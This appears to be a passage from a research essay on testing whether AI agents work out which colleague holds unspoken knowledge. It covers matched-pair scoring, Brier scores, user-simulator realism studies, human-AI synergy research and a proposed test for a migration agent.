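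D = P(writes to Bridget | Bridget attended) − P(writes to Bridget | Omar attended)

The score is how often an agent writes to Bridget when she attended, minus how often it writes to her when Omar attended. An agent that always writes to Bridget scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that tosses a coin. An agent that writes to her 90% of the time when she attended and 30% of the time when Omar attended scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

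The agent might just write to the last person it saw on any list. Researchers can check this by swapping the names on the record of a meeting about office parking. If the agent is reasoning about what people know, the swap should not change whom it writes to.

They can also remove the attendance record. The agent then reads exactly the same text whether Bridget or Omar knows about payroll, so its behaviour can differ only by chance. If it names Bridget with probability q, it is right with probability q in one episode and 1 − q in the other, so its average accuracy is one half whatever q is. A confident answer is unjustified even when it is correct. The agent should say that it does not know which of them to ask, or ask who was at the meeting. If an agent is right much more than half the time over many such pairs, the test is faulty. Perhaps the program that generates the tasks always puts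 the person who knows about payroll first in the list.

### Scoring stated probabilities

An agent that is unsure should be able to say how unsure it is. Researchers can ask it for the probability p that Bridget knows of a conflict, and set o to 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared error over N episodes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

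Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The table shows three agents on two pairs of episodes, one pair with a clue and one without. Bridget knows of the conflict in one episode of each pair.

| Agent | Stated probabilities with a clue (she knows, she doesn't) | Score | Stated probabilities without a clue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always confident that she knows | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.41 |
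| Always unsure | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Follows the clue | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the true probability is q, given what the agent has seen, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The expected score is lowest when p equals q, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. No agent can remove the q(1 − q) term, which is the uncertainty left by the evidence. A score of 0.25 is the best possible on the pair without a clue but poor on the pair with one, so researchers should report scores for the two kinds of pair separately.

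Asking the question can spoil the test by alerting the agent that Bridget may know of a conflict. Researchers can avoid this by copying the agent just before it acts, questioning only the copy, and letting the original continue. If the copy gives a 0.9 probability that Bridget knows of a conflict but the original never writes to her, the agent can report what she knows but does not act on it.

### Whether passing would show reasoning

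Hu and colleagues argue that people disagree about theory of mind in language models partly because they apply different standards. Some say a model has it if it draws the same conclusions as people from the same observations, while others also require it to reach them through the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues prefer the stricter standard. They imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, which a child or animal passes by touching a mark on its forehead after seeing it in a mirror, but this would not show that the robot recognised itself.

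An agent could similarly pass the payroll test by following the rule "write to whoever attended the meeting". Moore and colleagues make the same point about false-belief stories, where a person could answer correctly by assuming that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing beliefs to anyone.

Researchers can make such shortcuts fail by varying whether and how Bridget learns about payroll. She might be copied into an email, edit the payroll calendar herself, or attend the meeting but leave before the relevant item. Hu and colleagues also favour tests that keep the principle but change the situation. In one benchmark they recommend, a model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, then be tested on a scene in which a character goes through a hole in a barrier.

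Varied tests also involve other kinds of reasoning, so Hu and colleagues advise researchers to list these extra demands and test them separately. For example, an agent may ignore Bridget only because it does not know that a table lock stops other programs from writing. Hu and colleagues also recommend measuring how well people do, because people also make more mistakes when false-belief stories are altered.

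Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence of how it computes its answers. While a model processed stories about false beliefs, Sahin and colleagues removed its internal signal that marks a belief as out of date. The components that retrieve the answer then shifted their attention from the object's old location to its current one. Adding the signal during stories about true beliefs had the opposite effect. The model therefore uses the signal to select which location to attend to.

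Sahin and colleagues used stories that tested one person's belief and offered two possible answers. They left open whether the model can keep Alice's outdated belief separate from Bob's, as an agent needs to do with Bridget and Omar. Researchers could use the matched pairs to help test this in an open model. They could copy an internal signal from the episode in which Bridget attended into the one in which Omar attended, and see whether the agent now writes to Bridget. Outsiders cannot run this test on a model whose inner workings they cannot access.

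For a company choosing an agent, consistent behaviour across many new and varied test pairs matters more than whether the agent's computation resembles a person's. Evidence about the computation is still useful, because no set of test pairs will cover every situation the agent will meet.

### What happens with real people

The test also needs someone to play Bridget. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a persistent headache, and had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a health service, from self-care to an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

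| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used the models were worse at naming a relevant condition than those who didn't, and no better at choosing a service. The descriptions deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to judge what mattered, as Bridget does. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. One person seems to have held something back on purpose to test the model.

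Missing information explains only part of the failure. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. Roughly 26 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned one, and at least another 34 because people left it out of their answer even when the model had mentioned it. Choosing the right condition was not easy, since only about a third of those the models suggested were right.

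Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than people and failed on different problems. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of real participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. Bean and colleagues first released the study in April 2025, and the models they tested are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but the study gives no reason to assume that testing them with simulated patients would show whether they do.

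### How simulated people differ

A user simulator is a program, usually a language model, that plays the human in a test. Researchers use simulators because they are cheap and can repeat the same task thousands of times. A test of unsaid knowledge needs a simulator that leaves out what a person would leave out, but simulators' messages tend to include too much.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. A simulated customer might open with her full name, email address and order number, whereas a real one would say only that she needed help with a return. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini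 how real customers behave, some of its behaviors became more realistic, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) also reports that general-purpose models simulating users, such as GPT-5.6-Luna, reveal much more of the user's goal in the first message than real users do. Real users revealed 56% of their goal in that message, and UserLM-2.0, a model built to imitate users, came closer to that figure.

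A simulated Bridget may also mention payroll when the real one would not. The real Bridget may not know that payroll matters, but the model playing her may infer that it does because the test's instructions mention it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated pupils and simulated information seekers showed this "curse of knowledge".

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by limiting what the simulator says. The simulator in *MultiVerse* (2026) answers direct questions about its hidden facts and otherwise says little, though it may correct a mistake. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulator reveals a detail only when a question matches it. These rules make tests consistent but, as in HiL-Bench, they exclude most of what a real colleague might volunteer. A result would be more credible if it held with both a talkative simulator and a strict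 one.

Simulators may agree because they share the same error, as *Wrong Together* (2026) points out, so agreement between them is still not enough. It is also not enough for a simulator to look human. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators mistook the simulated user of a coding agent for the real one in 46% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But an annotator who reads a conversation may not notice that a real user would have left something out.

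Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, give the best case for simulators. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine models on maths problems or documents. When they gave GPT-4o a profile of each user to simulate, the correlation between assistants' ratings from simulated conversations and people's own ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents, at less than 3% of the cost of using people. The profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was trying to reproduce, so the simulator may do less well with new users. The correlations also measure agreement about which assistants are better, and a simulator can rank assistants well while telling all of them more than a real user would.

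The gap also depends on the person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shopping agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated users also predicted the results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent that works well with a simulated Bridget may therefore work less well with colleagues who write differently.

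As a sensible compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Researchers can then report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions still hold.

### Who adapts to whom

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied the reverse ability, how well people work out what a model knows. They reanalysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first worked alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Working with GPT-4o improved their results by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama improved them by 16.

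Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person i, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with a model (κ):

P(correct alone) = logit⁻¹(θᵢ − βⱼ)

P(correct with a model) = logit⁻¹(κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ))

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of question j for someone working alone, γⱼ is how much a model's help changes that difficulty, and logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability. People's ability alone and their ability with a model were only moderately correlated, at 0.34, so those who did best alone did not always do best with a model.

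GPT-4.1 then rated each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as telling the model what it needed to know or asking whether it might be wrong. People with higher ratings benefited more from the model, but they did not reliably perform better when working alone. When someone's messages showed more of these signs than usual, the model's replies tended to be better.

The ratings had a modest correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that solo ability did not predict. The scale also counted greetings and thanks, though a narrower version limited to knowledge and beliefs gave the same pattern. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that their study cannot establish cause. A clear message may get a better reply whether or not its writer considered what information the model had.

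They suggest that people adapt to current models, which do not yet adapt to people. They argue that if both adapted, some people should do unexpectedly well or badly with the model on particular questions. They looked for differences between people in how the benefit changed with difficulty, and found none. Their test would probably have detected such differences if they had amounted to at least 16% of the variation in how much people benefited overall.

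This supports the suggestion only weakly. A model that adapted equally well to everyone would raise all the scores without producing the pattern the study looked for. The study also never rated the models' replies for how well they suited each person. A multiple-choice question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so the models had little private information to discover. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are too old to show what current models do.

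Researchers could reverse the method to score agents. Each agent would do some tasks alone and others with many different people who hold facts it needs, and would get a separate score for each condition. Raters would look for signs in the agent's messages that it had considered what the other person knew, and researchers would test whether messages with those signs drew out more of the missing facts. They would have to control for the length of the messages and the number of questions, as Riedl and Weidmann did for length and number of turns.

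A stronger check would be to send some people an opening message that the agent wrote for someone else. If the agent adapts to individuals, these messages should work less well.

### A test for the migration agent

A complete test could begin with a program that invents a new office for each task. The program chooses the job that clashes with the migration, the nights that are safe, and the colleague who knows about the clash. It then produces several versions:

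1. The agent receives every relevant fact.
2. It receives only the instruction and its usual files, and can contact nobody.
3. The attendance record shows that Bridget knows, with a matching episode in which it shows that Omar does.
4. The record is missing, and either Bridget or Omar knows.
5. The names change only on the record of an irrelevant meeting.
6. The agent can open a complete job schedule, which shows that nothing else will write to the tables on Friday.

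Researchers fix in advance everything the agent reads before it first contacts someone or schedules the migration, so that matched episodes stay identical. They record whom it writes to, what it asks and whether it mentions the table locks. They also ask a copy of the agent how likely each colleague is to know of a conflict.

From that point on, volunteers play the colleagues. Each gets a briefing with about twenty facts but isn't told which one matters. They also have their own work to do, so a question interrupts them. They learn about the table locks only if the agent tells them. Some briefings forbid them to give a reason for avoiding Friday, and the agent loses points if it presses for one. Other volunteers take the agent's place to show how well people do with the same files.

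Counting a loss of 10 for each question and 100 for a failed job makes it possible to compare strategies. The table shows the average loss if versions 3, 4 and 6 are equally common, the colleague who knows always answers helpfully, and changing the date adds no loss. With ten colleagues, any of them may be the one who knows.

| Strategy | Two colleagues | Ten colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 67 | 67 |
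| Always ask Bridget and nobody else | 43 | 70 |
| Always ask everyone | 20 | 100 |
| Follow the evidence | 8 | 22 |

The agent that follows the evidence asks the person on the attendance record. If the record is missing, it asks colleagues one at a time until somebody warns it, and if the schedule is clear, it asks nobody. Asking everyone is almost as good as this strategy when there are two colleagues, but worse than never asking when there are ten, so the test needs a fairly large office to reward an agent for working out who knows.

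The evaluation could use simulated colleagues, some talkative and some strict, for thousands of tasks, and have volunteers repeat perhaps 200 matched pairs. If the agent wrote to Bridget in 90% of the episodes where she attended and 30% of those where Omar did, D would be 0.6, give or take about 0.08. That would be strong evidence that the agent's behaviour depended on who knew, as long as D stayed near zero when only the irrelevant record changed.

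An agent with a D near zero could still prevent most failures by asking many people. The company might reasonably use it in a small office, but should expect more interruptions with each colleague added.
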